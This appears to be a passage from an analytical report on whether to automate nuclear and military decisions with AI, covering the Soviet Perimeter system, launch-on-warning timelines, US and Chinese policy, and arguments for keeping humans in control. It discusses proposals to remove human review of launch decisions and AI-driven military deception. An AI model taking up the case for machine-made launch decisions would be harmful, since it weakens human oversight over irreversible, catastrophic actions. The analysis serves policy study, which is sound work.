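O'Brien (2019), in *Whither Skynet?*, rejected the claim that decision time was shrinking. Russia's new hypersonic glide vehicle is harder to track than an ordinary intercontinental missile, but it is slower over a long flight, which gives a president more warning. Cruise missiles fired from submarines off the American coast are a danger, but they have been for decades. Some American submarines armed with missiles are always at sea and would survive an attack on Washington.

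O'Brien's other objection is that the data may be false or missing. A rival has a strong incentive to feed false information to American sensors before a crisis. Once fighting starts, it may destroy the sensors and the communications links that carry their reports. A champion Go program always has accurate information about the board, but a machine in charge of retaliation would need some way to interpret a sensor that has stopped reporting. If it treats lost contact as an attack, a power failure or a third country that wanted a war could help start one, but if it ignores lost contact, a rival can disable the deterrent by cutting the links.

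An automatic reply also removes room to bargain. A human leader can let a small strike go unanswered, demand an explanation or accept an offer that arrives ten minutes into the crisis. Lowther and McGiffin have a partial answer, since a president could pre-approve mild responses to small attacks. But nobody can list in advance every apology, accident or ceasefire proposal that ought to stop a launch.

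The deterrence argument also depends on publicity, because an automatic response can't deter a rival that doesn't know about it. But if a rival learns that American retaliation depends on a computer's assessment of evidence, it will study how to corrupt that evidence. O'Brien would protect command in simpler ways that preserve retaliation and leave the judgement with people, such as mobile command posts, backup communications and more flying time for the president's aircraft. He also mentions a letter of last resort, the sealed instructions that a British prime minister leaves for submarine commanders in case the government is destroyed.

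### Perimeter, and the claim that it bought time

The best-known system of this kind is Perimeter, nicknamed the Dead Hand, which the Soviet Union put into service in 1985. Its designers wanted a launch order to reach Soviet missiles even if an American strike had killed the country's leaders and cut ordinary communications.

According to Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, Soviet missile forces in peacetime were physically unable to carry out a launch order until the leadership sent a preliminary command. This command opened the channels for a launch order but did not itself order a launch. The general secretary, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff probably all had to be on the call that approved it.

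The journalist Nicholas Thompson learned about the later steps from people including Valery Yarynich, a former Soviet colonel who had helped build the system. Thompson (2009), in *Inside the Apocalyptic Soviet Doomsday Machine*, described a chain of conditions:

1. A high official switched Perimeter on during a crisis.
2. The system monitored seismic, radiation and air-pressure sensors for a nuclear explosion on Soviet soil.
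3. If it registered one, it checked for a working link to the General Staff's war room. If the link held and perhaps 15 minutes to an hour passed without more signs of attack, the system shut down.
4. If the link was dead, authority to launch passed to whoever was on duty in a protected bunker, who might be a minister or a junior officer.
5. If that person chose to launch, command missiles would take off and radio orders to the weapons that had survived.

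The Soviet military rehearsed the last step on 13 November 1984. According to *Russia's Doomsday Weapons* (Blair, 1993), a radio station near Moscow sent a launch order to a rocket at the Kapustin Yar test site. The rocket flew within radio range of Kazakhstan and relayed the order to a long-range missile there, which left its silo and flew to a test area in Kamchatka. American intelligence tracked both missiles, and the exercise looked like an ordinary test.

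Accounts conflict on how much the people in the bunker decided. Blair, a former American missile launch officer, wrote that a small team carried out mechanical procedures and everything else was automatic. Yarynich told Thompson that the high command had rejected several fully automatic designs, and that the bunker crew could launch but didn't have to. Podvig cites Soviet documents from the 1980s that describe an automatic mode, which leaders would have activated in a threatening period, with a warning to the adversary. The idea lacked support, and the system never operated that way. His evidence and Yarynich's testimony make it more likely that a launch required a human decision, and Blair himself later called the system semi-automatic. But nobody outside Russia knows how much freedom the crew had.

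The United States gave a similar job to people. Blair reported that American commanders had advance authority to retaliate if they lost contact with national leaders and saw signs of nuclear explosions on American soil. For three decades the air force also kept a command plane in the air around the clock, with a crew who could send the launch order, and Washington told Moscow about it.

Yarynich and Alexander Zheleznyakov, a former Soviet space official, told Thompson that Perimeter was meant to keep Soviet leaders from launching in haste. After the United States put Pershing II missiles in West Germany in December 1983, Soviet planners expected only 10 to 15 minutes between a radar warning and impact. A leader who feared losing the ability to retaliate might launch on a doubtful signal. With Perimeter, he could switch the system on and wait, then switch it off if the signal turned out to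 be a flock of geese. Zheleznyakov said the aim was "to cool down all these hotheads and extremists". Moscow kept Perimeter secret, even from its own arms negotiators, which makes little sense if the purpose was to frighten the Americans.

In the terms of the air-base example, Perimeter was supposed to reduce L, the loss from being struck while waiting. The review could then go on until bombs had exploded, which is much easier to confirm than a distant launch. Lowther and McGiffin's system would instead shorten the review or skip it, and they noted that it would be far more than a dead man's switch.

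The obvious danger is a malfunction. RAND researchers named a false indication of attack by the Dead Hand as one of three main routes to an inadvertent nuclear war between the United States and Russia. Thompson asked Yarynich what would happen if several accidents together made the system falsely detect a war. Yarynich answered that a person would still have to launch. Thompson pointed out that this person would be a soldier trained to follow checklists, alone underground, with every instrument indicating that his country had been destroyed. When asked what he would do in that position, Yarynich said he didn't know. Human oversight in the bunker would therefore depend on a person with very little information, although leaders with more information would already have decided to switch the system on.

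The claim that Perimeter calmed Soviet leaders comes mainly from people who built the system or worked near it. There is no known crisis in which leaders switched it on and waited. Podvig's history suggests that the calm, so far as it existed, came largely from an older decision to absorb an attack before retaliating. Under the assumptions in one Soviet document, only about 15% of mobile launchers would survive, but these could still destroy 80 targets in the United States. Soviet leaders could also choose not to retaliate, for example after a single explosion that looked like an accident.

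Assured retaliation also doesn't remove every reason to strike first. In November 2018 Viktor Yesin, a former chief of staff of Russia's strategic missile forces, said that Russia would have to adopt a pre-emptive doctrine if American missiles returned to Europe. The blog post *“Dead Hand” Alive and Modernized?* translated his remarks alongside a report that Russia had modernised Perimeter. A retired general's warning isn't policy, and he may have meant it to pressure Washington, but he didn't treat Perimeter as a reason to stay calm.

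### What Washington and Beijing have adopted

The Pentagon's AI Acceleration Strategy, which Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued in January 2026, treats military AI as a race. Hegseth told the department that moving too slowly was a greater risk than imperfectly aligned AI, and he wanted the military to have the newest commercial models within 30 days of their public release. One of the strategy's projects is to develop AI agents for battle management, from planning a campaign to carrying out strikes. These instructions concern how fast to adopt AI and don't transfer the authority to use force to a machine. When Hegseth issued them, Directive 3000.09 still required appropriate human judgement over autonomous weapons.

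Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September 2026 and said that a four-star general or admiral would lead it. He warned that the pace of war was outrunning the process behind it, according to The Korea Times' *Pentagon creates 'Autowarcom' to expand AI and drone capabilities* (2026). He seems to have meant mainly procurement, since Oliverio (2026), in *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare*, described the command's purpose as fixing an acquisition system that lags behind technology. The command will have "service-like authorities", according to Yeni Safak's *US defense chief creates four-star Autonomous Warfare Command*, which presumably means some of the powers to buy equipment and train people that normally belong to the army, navy or air force. Each service will also set up its own component of the command, as Myers and Tucker (2026) reported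 in *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command*.

A military that buys drones faster can still require strict human approval for each strike, or require none. Since American combatant commands usually direct operations, the new command may have to decide how much approval to require for its own forces. A Chinese planner can't tell from Hegseth's remark about the pace of war whether American officers will have four minutes or four seconds to decide.

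Chinese military writers use the word "intelligentised" for warfare in which AI shapes sensing, planning and command. The Chinese government said in its 2019 defence white paper that such warfare was on the horizon. Some Chinese officers have gone further and anticipated a battlefield "singularity", when people can no longer keep up with the speed of machine decisions. Elsa Kania, an American analyst of the Chinese military, documented their views in 2017. The officers' essays are forecasts and arguments, and they don't show what a Chinese commander may delegate to machines today.

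Beijing's official statements on human authority are more cautious. In 2021 China called for weapons that use AI to remain under human control. But in a 2018 paper for the United Nations talks, it described the autonomous weapons that concerned it as ones no human could stop once they had started. A very fast weapon with an off switch would fall outside that description, even if no operator could reach the switch in time.

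### Which decisions each argument covers

At the air base, the argument from physics justifies letting interceptors fire at incoming missiles within limits set by people. It doesn't justify an automatic strike on the launchers, because destroying them can't stop missiles already in the air. The strike might prevent a second salvo, but a mistake would start a war, so the officers' judgement matters far more in that decision. The same distinction applies to cyber operations. A few seconds can matter when software disconnects a state's own infected computers, but they rarely matter as much when it retaliates by breaking into a foreign network. Forged evidence may also have led it to target the wrong country.

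Deterrence depends on a rival expecting retaliation, but the retaliation can come hours after the attack. This is a reason to have hidden submarines, spare command posts and, in the worst case, people authorized in advance to retaliate who can still judge what has happened. The case for automation is weak for the United States and stronger for a state with few missiles and one vulnerable capital, though better protection would be safer than automation for that state too.

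The relief argument supports even narrower delegation. Leaders would have to switch on the system themselves, and the system could act only after nuclear explosions and the loss of central command. A crew would make the final choice. A system that launches on warning can't offer the same relief, because it may act before anyone discovers that the alarm was false. Lowther and McGiffin's proposal would take away the minutes that Perimeter's builders claimed to have given their leaders.

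## The case that states will keep humans in charge for their own reasons

No government has publicly adopted an AI system like the one Lowther and McGiffin proposed. Some analysts think this is because rulers want to decide for themselves whether to go to war, and officers don't want weapons they can't rely on. If so, human control could survive without a treaty. In KBIA's *A new book asks if AI can cause the kinds of nuclear disasters* (2023), RAND researcher Edward Geist said the military is "not so eager to replace human decision-makers with machines", though it is very interested in other uses of AI.

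### The always/never dilemma

Political leaders want nuclear weapons that always work when they order a launch, even just after a surprise attack, but never go off by accident or without their permission. Specialists call the conflict between these demands the always/never dilemma. A coded lock on a warhead stops a rogue officer, but it also stops a loyal one who can't get the code because an attack has destroyed the capital. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019), in *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, cite the political scientist Scott Sagan's judgement that no organisation can fully satisfy both demands.

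An automatic launch system would help with "always", because it could retaliate after the leaders were dead. But it would make "never" much harder to guarantee, since a false alarm could start a war. Horowitz and colleagues think nuclear weapons are so destructive that armed forces are cautious with them and strongly prefer human control. They are less confident that bureaucracies that did automate would manage the risks well.

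American history offers evidence against the claim that leaders won't give this decision away. In May 1957, President Eisenhower authorised the armed forces to use nuclear weapons when there was no time for a presidential decision. *When the Urgency of Time and Circumstances Clearly Does Not Permit* (Feaver and Geers, 2017) reports that he wrote parts of the instructions himself, and that up to seven senior commanders held launch authority between his presidency and Gerald Ford's. General Curtis LeMay, who ran the bomber force, told a presidential commission in 1957 that he would destroy Soviet planes on the ground if he saw them massing for an attack, which would have been a first strike on his own judgement.

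A later plan, Project Furtherance, provided for a full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China if the president was dead or missing. In 1968 Lyndon Johnson's advisers recommended letting commanders respond against only one of the two countries and having them answer a conventional attack without nuclear weapons.

Feaver and Geers point out that predelegation works only if the commander already has everything needed to launch. No lock can then enforce the president's conditions, so the president must rely on the commander's integrity. Giles David Arceneaux, a political scientist who studies nuclear command, argues that delegating this authority early in a crisis endangers stability. Presidents accepted such risks because they feared losing the ability to retaliate.

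But they did so reluctantly, and they gave the authority to officers they could brief and replace. Washington reportedly planned in 1976 to withdraw at least some of that authority. The record therefore supports the weaker claim that leaders keep the decision unless they expect an attack to prevent them from making it. A secure second strike reduces that fear. Johnson (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Warfare*, expects states that are less sure of their second strike to be more inclined to automate, and he names China, North Korea, Pakistan and perhaps Russia.

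### Party control of the Chinese military

Authoritarian rulers also have reason to keep control because their own armed forces could overthrow them. Mao Zedong wrote in 1938 that the gun must never command the Communist Party, and the People's Liberation Army still answers to the Party. Xi Jinping chairs the commission that runs the army, and political commissars share authority with commanders. The Party seems unlikely to let a computer act alone when it works this hard to stop its generals from doing so.

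But the same fear is a reason to distrust the people in the chain of command. In 2023 Xi replaced both the commander and the commissar of the Rocket Force, which operates China's land-based nuclear missiles, with outsiders from the navy and the air force. In October 2025 the Party announced that it had expelled the new commander and eight other senior officers. Horowitz and colleagues suggest that a nuclear-armed regime that fears a coup might automate its forces so that a few trusted people could control them. They were writing about such regimes in general, and the purges don't show that Beijing has reached this conclusion.

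Distrust of officers gives a leader good reason to automate the carrying out of orders, but little reason to automate the decision to give them. Electronic locks and automatic transmission of orders give him more power, because fewer officers can disobey him or act without him. Software that decides whether to launch would take power away from him and give some of it to the people who write, update and guard the software, who could be disloyal too. Even automating the carrying out of orders weakens human oversight, since it removes people who might have questioned a mistaken order.

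The argument from party control is weakest when the leader expects to be dead or cut off. Eisenhower could delegate his authority to generals, but a leader who distrusts his generals can't safely do this and may prefer a machine that retaliates after his death. Chinese officials also worry more about missing a real attack than about a false alarm, according to research that Horowitz and colleagues cite. But the Soviet leadership was also authoritarian and feared a strike on the capital, and according to the best evidence it still left Perimeter's final decision to a crew.

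### Unreliable AI as a military liability

Commanders have practical reasons to limit a system that may fail when they need it. In 2007, a software fault made eight American F-22 fighters lose their navigation, fuel subsystems and some communications as they crossed the international date line on an ordinary flight. In combat, the same fault could have led to the loss of the aircraft.

Some of AI's weaknesses are worse in nuclear operations. Schwartz and Horowitz (2025), in *Out of the Loop Again*, note that AI systems have little real-world data on nuclear war to learn from. Johnson adds that human errors seldom repeat in the same way, while AI systems may all fail at once and keep failing. For example, a hundred copies of one program might all misread the same flock of birds on radar, which would be unlikely with a hundred human operators.

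The air-base example shows how much an unreliable alarm helps to keep humans in charge. Suppose the alarm is right only 90% of the time instead of 95%. Striking at once is then worth −1, and deferring to a perfect judge is worth 9. With L at 20, waiting is better than striking whenever p is below 0.5, so the home side needs to be only 20% sure that its rival will wait. At 95% accuracy it had to be 70% sure, so this reason for keeping humans involved weakens as the machine improves.

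Commanders may also stop limiting AI before it is reliable. In 2019, Horowitz and colleagues wrote that machine learning wasn't mature enough to run high-risk tasks without human control, and they expected risk-averse bureaucracies to adopt it slowly. Hegseth's 2026 strategy pushes for faster adoption. Airlines and nuclear power plants can put safety ahead of nearly everything else, but an armed force also has to be able to win. It may accept a failure rate in cheap drones that it would never accept in a missile silo, especially once it is losing people in a war.

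### Geist's argument from uncertainty

Geist made a different argument in his 2023 book *Deterrence under Uncertainty*. He thinks computers can't be counted on to combine data from satellites, drones and other sensors well enough for an attacker to find all of a rival's mobile missiles and submarines. Some analysts expect AI to do this. If it could, the rival would have to launch quickly or lose them.

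Lin (2025), in *More Data Is Not the Answer*, a review of the book, gives two reasons. First, the data may be false, because a sensor is faulty or the enemy planted it. An analyst needs a theory to decide which reports to ignore, and the reports can't supply that theory. Second, many different battlefield situations could produce the same sensor data, and the computation needed to sort through them can grow faster than computing power.

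In a simplified example, a satellite finds 30 objects, each of which may be a launcher or a decoy. There are 2³⁰ possible combinations, or about a billion. Ten more objects would raise that to about a trillion. More sensors would rule out some combinations but would also give the software more reports to reconcile.

As Lin notes, though, the computational result applies to the worst cases, and the cases commanders meet may be easier. Software can also compute an approximate answer, which may be good enough for aiming artillery. But if the software finds only 95 of 100 launchers before a disarming nuclear strike, the other five can still retaliate.

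The side that is hiding can also respond. It knows its own forces and can test decoys in simulations, while the attacker has to plan without knowing what the decoys look like. Geist's "fog-of-war machines" would use AI to deceive an enemy in this way. Karadeniz (2025), in *Deterrence under Uncertainty*, a review with the same title as Geist's book, counts them among the book's most inventive ideas. *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (Burdette 2026), a RAND report that Geist helped write, recommends that the US military use AI for deception. It also recommends mission command, which delegates decisions about how to carry out a commander's intent to human subordinates.

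If neither side can be confident of disarming the other, both gain less by hurrying. This argument works well for hidden nuclear forces but much less well for an air base, whose location the rival already knows. Commanders who know that the enemy may have faked what their screens show also have a selfish reason to have a person check it.

Uncertainty can also make leaders act faster. Rose Gottemoeller, a former American arms control negotiator, has warned that secure retaliatory forces are becoming vulnerable to detection. A government that believes her may act quickly even if Geist is right about the mathematics. Johnson thinks uncertainty about AI might make an adversary more cautious but might also tempt a weaker state to delegate decisions to machines for their deterrent effect. Nikita Lalwani and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment told Luisa Rodriguez in a November 2025 interview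 that AI could leave dangerously little time to respond even if deterrence remained intact.

Deception also works on people. In the KBIA interview, Geist described a president who mistakes a real attack for a false alarm and fails to retaliate until it is too late. Supporters of an automatic response could cite the same example, since this is the failure they want to prevent.

### What the nuclear powers have said

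The United States, Britain and France made their clearest joint promise in a 2022 United Nations working paper. They committed to maintaining human control and involvement for "all actions critical to informing and executing" their decisions on nuclear use. The 2022 American Nuclear Posture Review repeated the commitment. In its defence AI strategy that year, Britain also promised to keep its nuclear weapons under human political control at all times, however it used AI.

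Shanahan points out that the joint paper doesn't mention AI. Nearly the same words appeared as a best practice in a draft of Washington's Political Declaration on the responsible military use of AI, but the published version doesn't mention nuclear weapons.

In May 2024 Paul Dean, a State Department official, publicly urged Russia and China to match the three countries' commitment. China accepted the principle in its joint statement with the United States that November. The Chinese government had already said, in more general terms, that military AI should remain safe, controllable and under human control. Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026) set out this position in *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* They are scholars at Chinese universities and don't speak for Beijing.

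Russia has said less about this. In January 2022 it joined the other four countries in a statement that each intended to strengthen its measures against unauthorised or unintended nuclear use. The statement didn't mention AI or say that a human must decide. Sun Chenghao, one of the Chinese scholars, wrote that China and the United States should encourage Russia, Britain and France to adopt the principle of human control. Because he included Britain and France, his remark is weak evidence that Russia had refused.

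These declarations fit the view that leaders want to keep the decision for themselves. They are less useful for predicting what leaders would do under pressure, because each government promised only what it already preferred. The most demanding word in the Western text is "informing". If the three governments took it literally, it would cover warning systems and intelligence analysis as well as the launch order.

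### The smaller decisions before a launch

The best reply to all four arguments is that self-interest protects the final nuclear decision much better than the decisions that lead up to it. A president would notice a proposal to let software launch missiles, but probably wouldn't notice when a command replaces its image-analysis program or a headquarters lets software rank which radar tracks an officer sees first. The unit that makes such a change gains speed, while the risk falls mainly on people who never approved it.

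Small errors can accumulate. If information passes through five programs that are each right 98% of the time, and their errors are independent, all five will be right only about 90% of the time.

Soviet leaders kept their authority but relied on a misleading computer program, VRYAN, which the KGB built to compare Soviet and American strength and warn when the Soviet Union would need to strike first. According to Horowitz and colleagues, intelligence officers tended to send in reports that matched what the leaders already believed about American intentions. The program's assessments then reinforced those beliefs. The data stayed skewed even though the leaders had every reason to want accurate warnings.

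Qi Haotian of Peking University, writing in the collection by Xiao and colleagues, makes a similar point about newer systems. He says AI is embedded at many points in complex systems of people and machines, so the problem isn't simply "controlling the button". Sun considers a complete ban on AI in nuclear command, control and communications unrealistic. He would instead break nuclear operations into separate steps and look for the risks in each.

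American officials also treat human authority over decisions as separate from the speed of those decisions. General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, told senators in March 2025 that his command would use AI to "enable and accelerate decision-making" while keeping AI subordinate to humans. Even if the command keeps both promises, humans may have less time to decide and fewer independent facts than before.

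### What would count against the view

The clearest evidence against the view would be a state that let software order a nuclear launch even though its submarines were well hidden and its leaders well protected. If a state that feared losing its leaders in the first minutes of an attack did the same, that would fit the American record and would show only how far the exception extends. In China's case, the telling evidence would be a rule that let a machine launch on warning without the approval of the Party's leaders, which no general may do.

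Below the nuclear level, the claim that militaries will limit their use of unreliable AI would look wrong if commanders kept giving a system more authority after it had misidentified targets in exercises. Geist's argument would be much weaker if states whose missiles were hard to find shortened human review anyway.

Exercises could also test whether leaders control the advice they receive. Organisers could plant an error in an AI-produced assessment and check whether senior officials found it and could say which parts of their briefing came from software. If they usually failed, states' self-interest would not have kept humans in charge, even if a human still gave every launch order.

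## How much time there is and how leaders respond when it is short

How much a state loses by waiting for a human decision depends on the kind of attack and on which of its forces would survive. A president who learns of missiles coming from Russia has only minutes to decide, but American submarines could still retaliate the next day. Officers at an air base who have four minutes to decide may have no aircraft left when that time runs out.

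### A missile attack minute by minute

The Congressional Research Service, which advises American lawmakers, gives flight times similar to Lowther and McGiffin's: about 30 minutes for a missile from Russia, and perhaps half that for one from a submarine near the coast. Some analysts estimate that the president would have less than ten minutes to decide. Blair (2019), a former launch officer, worked out how the rest of the time would be spent in *The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process*, assuming a Russian attack and a prompt American response.

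| Minutes after the Russian launch | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 | An infrared satellite detects the missile's exhaust |
| 4 | Warning crews report how confident they are that the threat is real |
| 4–9 | If confidence is medium or high, officers notify the president and call any advisers they can reach |
| 9–10 | The head of Strategic Command explains the threat and the options, and recommends a response |
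| 10–17 | The president deliberates while ground radars pick up the missiles |
| 17–17.5 | The president gives the order and proves his identity with a code |
| 18–22 | The Pentagon sends the order, and crews check that it is genuine |
| 22–27 | Land-based missiles leave their silos |
| 27–30 | Russian warheads begin to explode on American soil |
| 35–40 | American submarines begin to fire |

The president gives the launch order about 13 minutes after the warning crews report, and spends at most seven of those minutes deliberating. Senior advisers sometimes fail to join the call in time, and those who do join only listen unless the president asks for their views. The order is about half as long as a tweet. Lewis, in *Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?*, notes that nobody can countermand the order if the alarm turns out to be false.

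Cutting out the president's deliberation would save up to seven minutes, but the radars confirm the attack during those minutes. Until then the evidence comes from satellites. An automatic launch at minute ten would therefore remove an independent check as well as the president's judgement.

Automating the launch decision might not save American silos from a submarine's missile. Even with no time spent on deliberation, the other steps in Blair's schedule would not get the first American missile in the air until about minute 15, when the submarine's missile could already be landing. His schedule is for missiles fired from Russia, so the early steps might go faster in a closer attack. But to launch in time, an automatic system would probably also have to replace much of the work warning crews do to catch false alarms.

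### Launch on warning

In Blair's schedule the president launches on warning, relying on sensors alone, so that the land-based missiles leave before the attack destroys them. The Arms Control Association's *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority* gives another reason to launch on warning. American nuclear command and communications are so vulnerable that an attack could leave many weapons intact but nobody able to order their use.

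Americans have argued about launch on warning since the Cold War. According to the National Security Archive (2019), the science adviser Richard Garwin saw it as a way to strengthen deterrence, while Fred Iklé, later an official under Reagan, attacked it in the Washington Post. Blair became its most persistent critic.

Critics of the option to launch quickly point out that American sensors gave several false warnings during the Cold War, and that a president without this option would have to wait for better evidence. Defenders reply that a president can already choose to wait, and is unlikely to mistake an ambiguous signal for an all-out attack. They think having both options strengthens deterrence.

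The defenders' reply is stronger on a quiet day than in a crisis. Suppose a warning system never misses an attack but gives a false alarm on one day in 1,000. If the chance of an attack on a quiet day is one in a million, an alarm is about 99.9% likely to be false. If leaders in a crisis put the chance at one in 100, they should think the same alarm is about 91% likely to be real. The difference comes entirely from their estimate of the chance of attack, which may be wrong because they have misjudged their rival.

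The alternative to launching on warning is to absorb the attack and retaliate with the forces that remain. The Council on Foreign Relations notes that this gives the president more time and lowers the risk of retaliating against a false alarm. Any nuclear explosion on American soil would be a catastrophe, but launching on warning wouldn't prevent one, since retaliation can't stop missiles already in flight.

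A secure second strike lets leaders wait. In Blair's timeline, US submarines begin to fire only after Russian warheads have exploded, so that part of the response doesn't depend on launching early. Bombers would begin their attacks eight to 12 hours after the Russian launch. The submarines still need an order, so someone with authority must survive and be able to reach them. The United States has an alternate command centre, a command plane near Washington and the Strategic Command headquarters in Nebraska in case the Pentagon's war room is destroyed.

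American warning crews also accept more false alarms when there is less time. The Nautilus Institute's *USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16 Missile EW and NC3* (2026), based on a redacted military instruction, describes a doctrine of accepting possible false warnings of attacks within a region to gain time to raise the alert. This is sensible if the alert sends people to shelters, but it would be dangerous if the same alert could trigger a strike.

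### China's move towards a faster response

For decades China had little use for launch on warning. It had about 200 warheads, stored them apart from its missiles and promised never to use nuclear weapons first. Defence24's *Launch on warning* explains that a few extra minutes would have made no difference, because China planned to respond after an attack had landed rather than when it detected one coming.

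Chinese forces are developing what they call early warning counterstrike, which is similar to launch on warning. According to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China 2025* (2025), Chinese satellites can reportedly detect an intercontinental missile within 90 seconds of launch and alert a command centre within three to four minutes. These times are close to the American ones in Blair's schedule. China has probably loaded more than 100 silos with solid-fuel missiles, and in December 2024 it launched several intercontinental missiles in quick succession from a training centre. The Pentagon thinks China probably made progress towards early warning counterstrike in 2024 and will keep training for it through the decade.

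David Logan and Phillip Saunders, who study the Chinese military, concluded in July 2025 that China had everything it needs to launch on warning: sensors, forces ready to launch within minutes, and a command chain that can decide in time. This capability doesn't show that Chinese leaders intend to do so in every case.

China's warning network is also fragile. Estimates of its early-warning satellites range from three to five, and Defence24 notes that with only three, the loss of one could blind the system. Detection would then depend on ground radars alone, and Chinese reports put their range at about 4,000 kilometres, which a long-range missile covers in roughly ten minutes. If one or two satellites were damaged, China's leaders could therefore lose more than half their warning time, and they might not know whether the damage was an accident or the start of an attack.

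China rejects the American description of its intentions. Responding to a draft of the Pentagon's report, its embassy in Washington said that China kept its nuclear forces at the minimum its security required, according to Avaz's *Kina gradi nuklearnu silu bez presedana, raspoređuje više od 100 raketa*. Beijing also repeated its promise not to use nuclear weapons first. Launching on warning is compatible with that promise if the warning is correct, but if China launched on a false alarm, it would be the first to use them.

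Kristensen, Korda and colleagues estimate in *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (2026) that China has about 600 warheads, and the Pentagon expects it to have more than 1,000 by 2030. A larger arsenal gives China more time to decide only if enough of it would survive an attack. China has the most to gain from launching its silo-based missiles early, because the silos' locations are known.

### Whether AI could find hidden missiles

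Shanahan warns that AI systems that could reliably locate mobile launchers and submarines could make a pre-emptive strike more tempting, especially if the state with the better tracking also automated its decisions.

Some Chinese military researchers doubt that China's nuclear arsenal would survive an American strike guided by AI. The New York Times reported this in November 2026 after reviewing more than 100 Chinese studies, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Nucléaire : l'armée chinoise craint que l'IA des États-Unis ne détruise ses missiles* (2026). Two researchers at China's Academy of Military Sciences wrote that AI could cut the time the United States takes to make a nuclear decision from 15–30 minutes to 90 seconds or less. These fears and forecasts don't show that AI can find mobile or hidden missiles.

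The 90-second figure is hard to reconcile with Blair's timeline, in which American warning crews take four minutes just to make their first report. The figure also matters little for a surprise first strike, because the attacker can deliberate for weeks beforehand. An attacker needs speed mainly against mobile launchers, which can move after a satellite has found them.

Even very good tracking might not let an attacker destroy all of a rival's mobile launchers. Suppose an attacker has a 99% chance of finding and destroying each of 100 launchers, and each attempt is independent. The chance of destroying all of them is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. In practice the attempts wouldn't be fully independent, because an advance in sensors could expose every launcher and a good decoy could protect many. An attacker with strong missile defences might also accept a few surviving launchers.

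Geist's doubts about combining sensor data are another reason to think that hidden forces can stay hidden. But Chinese leaders will act on what they believe, and Gerald Brown, a former State Department analyst, thinks they believe AI makes it much harder for their missiles to survive. If he is right, they could feel pressure to launch early even though their mobile missiles are safer than they fear.

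### Attacks at shorter range

A hypersonic glide vehicle flies at more than five times the speed of sound. It shortens the warning mainly by flying lower than an intercontinental ballistic missile, which reaches higher speeds. At a height of 40 kilometres, the glide vehicle stays below a ground radar's horizon until it is about 800 kilometres away. At ten times the speed of sound, it covers that distance in four to five minutes, about as long as the officers at the air base have. Satellites may detect the launch sooner, but their data may not show where a manoeuvring weapon will land.

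Missile defence leaves even less time. A ship has roughly 30 to 90 seconds against a low-flying missile, by the earlier calculation. Johnson notes that the land-based American Patriot and THAAD systems can already track and engage targets without human intervention.

Some of the delay in air combat comes from the distance between the aircraft and its operator. If a drone sends video through a satellite in geostationary orbit, the picture and the returning command travel more than 140,000 kilometres, which takes about half a second. The operator also needs time to look and think. Half a second can matter when two aircraft are manoeuvring against each other, but hardly matters when a drone has been following a truck for an hour.

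### Fast intrusions and slow effects

Malicious software can spread within minutes, as the Slammer worm did, but states often prepare cyber attacks long before they use them. The U.S. Department of Defense says that Chinese operators in the Volt Typhoon campaign gained access to American infrastructure so that China could disrupt it in a future crisis. The disruption might begin within a second of the command, but its military value would depend on how long the system stayed down and how quickly the Americans found a substitute. The department thinks China could disrupt a natural gas pipeline for days to weeks, so an extra hour of human review before such an attack would usually change little.

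Attackers do have one reason to hurry. They may lose their access if the defender updates its software or discovers the intrusion, so they may want to use it early in a war. They can't be sure how long they have, but it is usually more than a few seconds.

A state that retaliates within minutes of a cyberattack may not yet know who carried it out. Identifying the attacker is slow because attackers work through other people's computers. In 2024, state-sponsored Chinese operators infected 200,000 devices around the world, including home-office routers, and such networks can hide where an attack comes from. Investigators have to trace the traffic through these devices, often across several countries, and decide whether code associated with one group was actually used by that group. They also have to judge the intruder's purpose, because the same access can be used for spying or sabotage.

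In *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability*, the political scientist Jacquelyn Schneider argues that a network's design affects how tempting it is to attack. A network with a few large hubs is efficient, but an attacker can be fairly confident that disabling one hub will do widespread damage. That confidence is greatest if the network carries only nuclear traffic. A network with many small nodes and alternative routes is harder to disable, but if it also carries conventional military traffic, its complexity makes accidental nuclear use more likely. The most resilient design has many routes and keeps nuclear traffic separate, but it is the least efficient and most expensive.

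The times and losses differ greatly between these kinds of attack.

| Domain | Time available | Time human review takes | What waiting can lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intercontinental missiles | About 30 minutes from Russia, according to the Congressional Research Service | About 13 minutes from first report to order in Blair's timeline | Missiles in silos, and perhaps command centres |
| Submarine-launched missiles | About 15 minutes from nearby waters, according to the Arms Control Association | Possibly longer than the flight, on Blair's timings | The same, with less chance for leaders to escape |
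| Hypersonic weapons | Four to five minutes after ground radar detects the glide vehicle calculated above | Depends on who must approve | A base or ship, and the forces on it |
| Missile defence | About 30 to 90 seconds against a low-flying anti-ship missile, as calculated earlier | Little or none if people set the limits beforehand | The ship or base under attack |
| Air and drone combat | Depends on range and speed | At least half a second for the satellite link calculated above, plus the operator's thinking time | An aircraft or a passing target |
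| Cyber operations | Minutes to contain a worm like Slammer, but far longer to prepare a targeted attack | No fixed limit for attribution | Services for days to weeks, according to the U.S. Department of Defense |

### What players did when their communications might fail

Flight times can't show how leaders will behave. *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) reports on wargames with 580 players, run to see how people react when a cyber attack could stop them from launching nuclear weapons. Each of the 115 teams, usually four to six people, played the cabinet of a fictional nuclear state. In the first scenario, an equally powerful neighbour seizes a border region after stirring up a revolt there. In the second, the neighbour invades and considers using nuclear weapons first.

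The researchers randomly assigned the teams to four groups. One group had a cyber exploit, a way into the enemy's NC3 that would probably stop the enemy from launching. Another learned that the enemy had such an exploit against them. A third faced both conditions, and a fourth faced neither. Each team wrote a plan for each scenario, and players explained their choices in surveys.

None of the teams that were only vulnerable used nuclear weapons in either scenario, and in the second they were the least likely to put their nuclear forces on alert. They should have been the most aggressive if fear of losing nuclear weapons drives leaders to use them first. Some players said they doubted whether their weapons would work. Ellsberg's formula allows for this result, because vulnerability can make a first strike less promising as well as making it worse to be struck.

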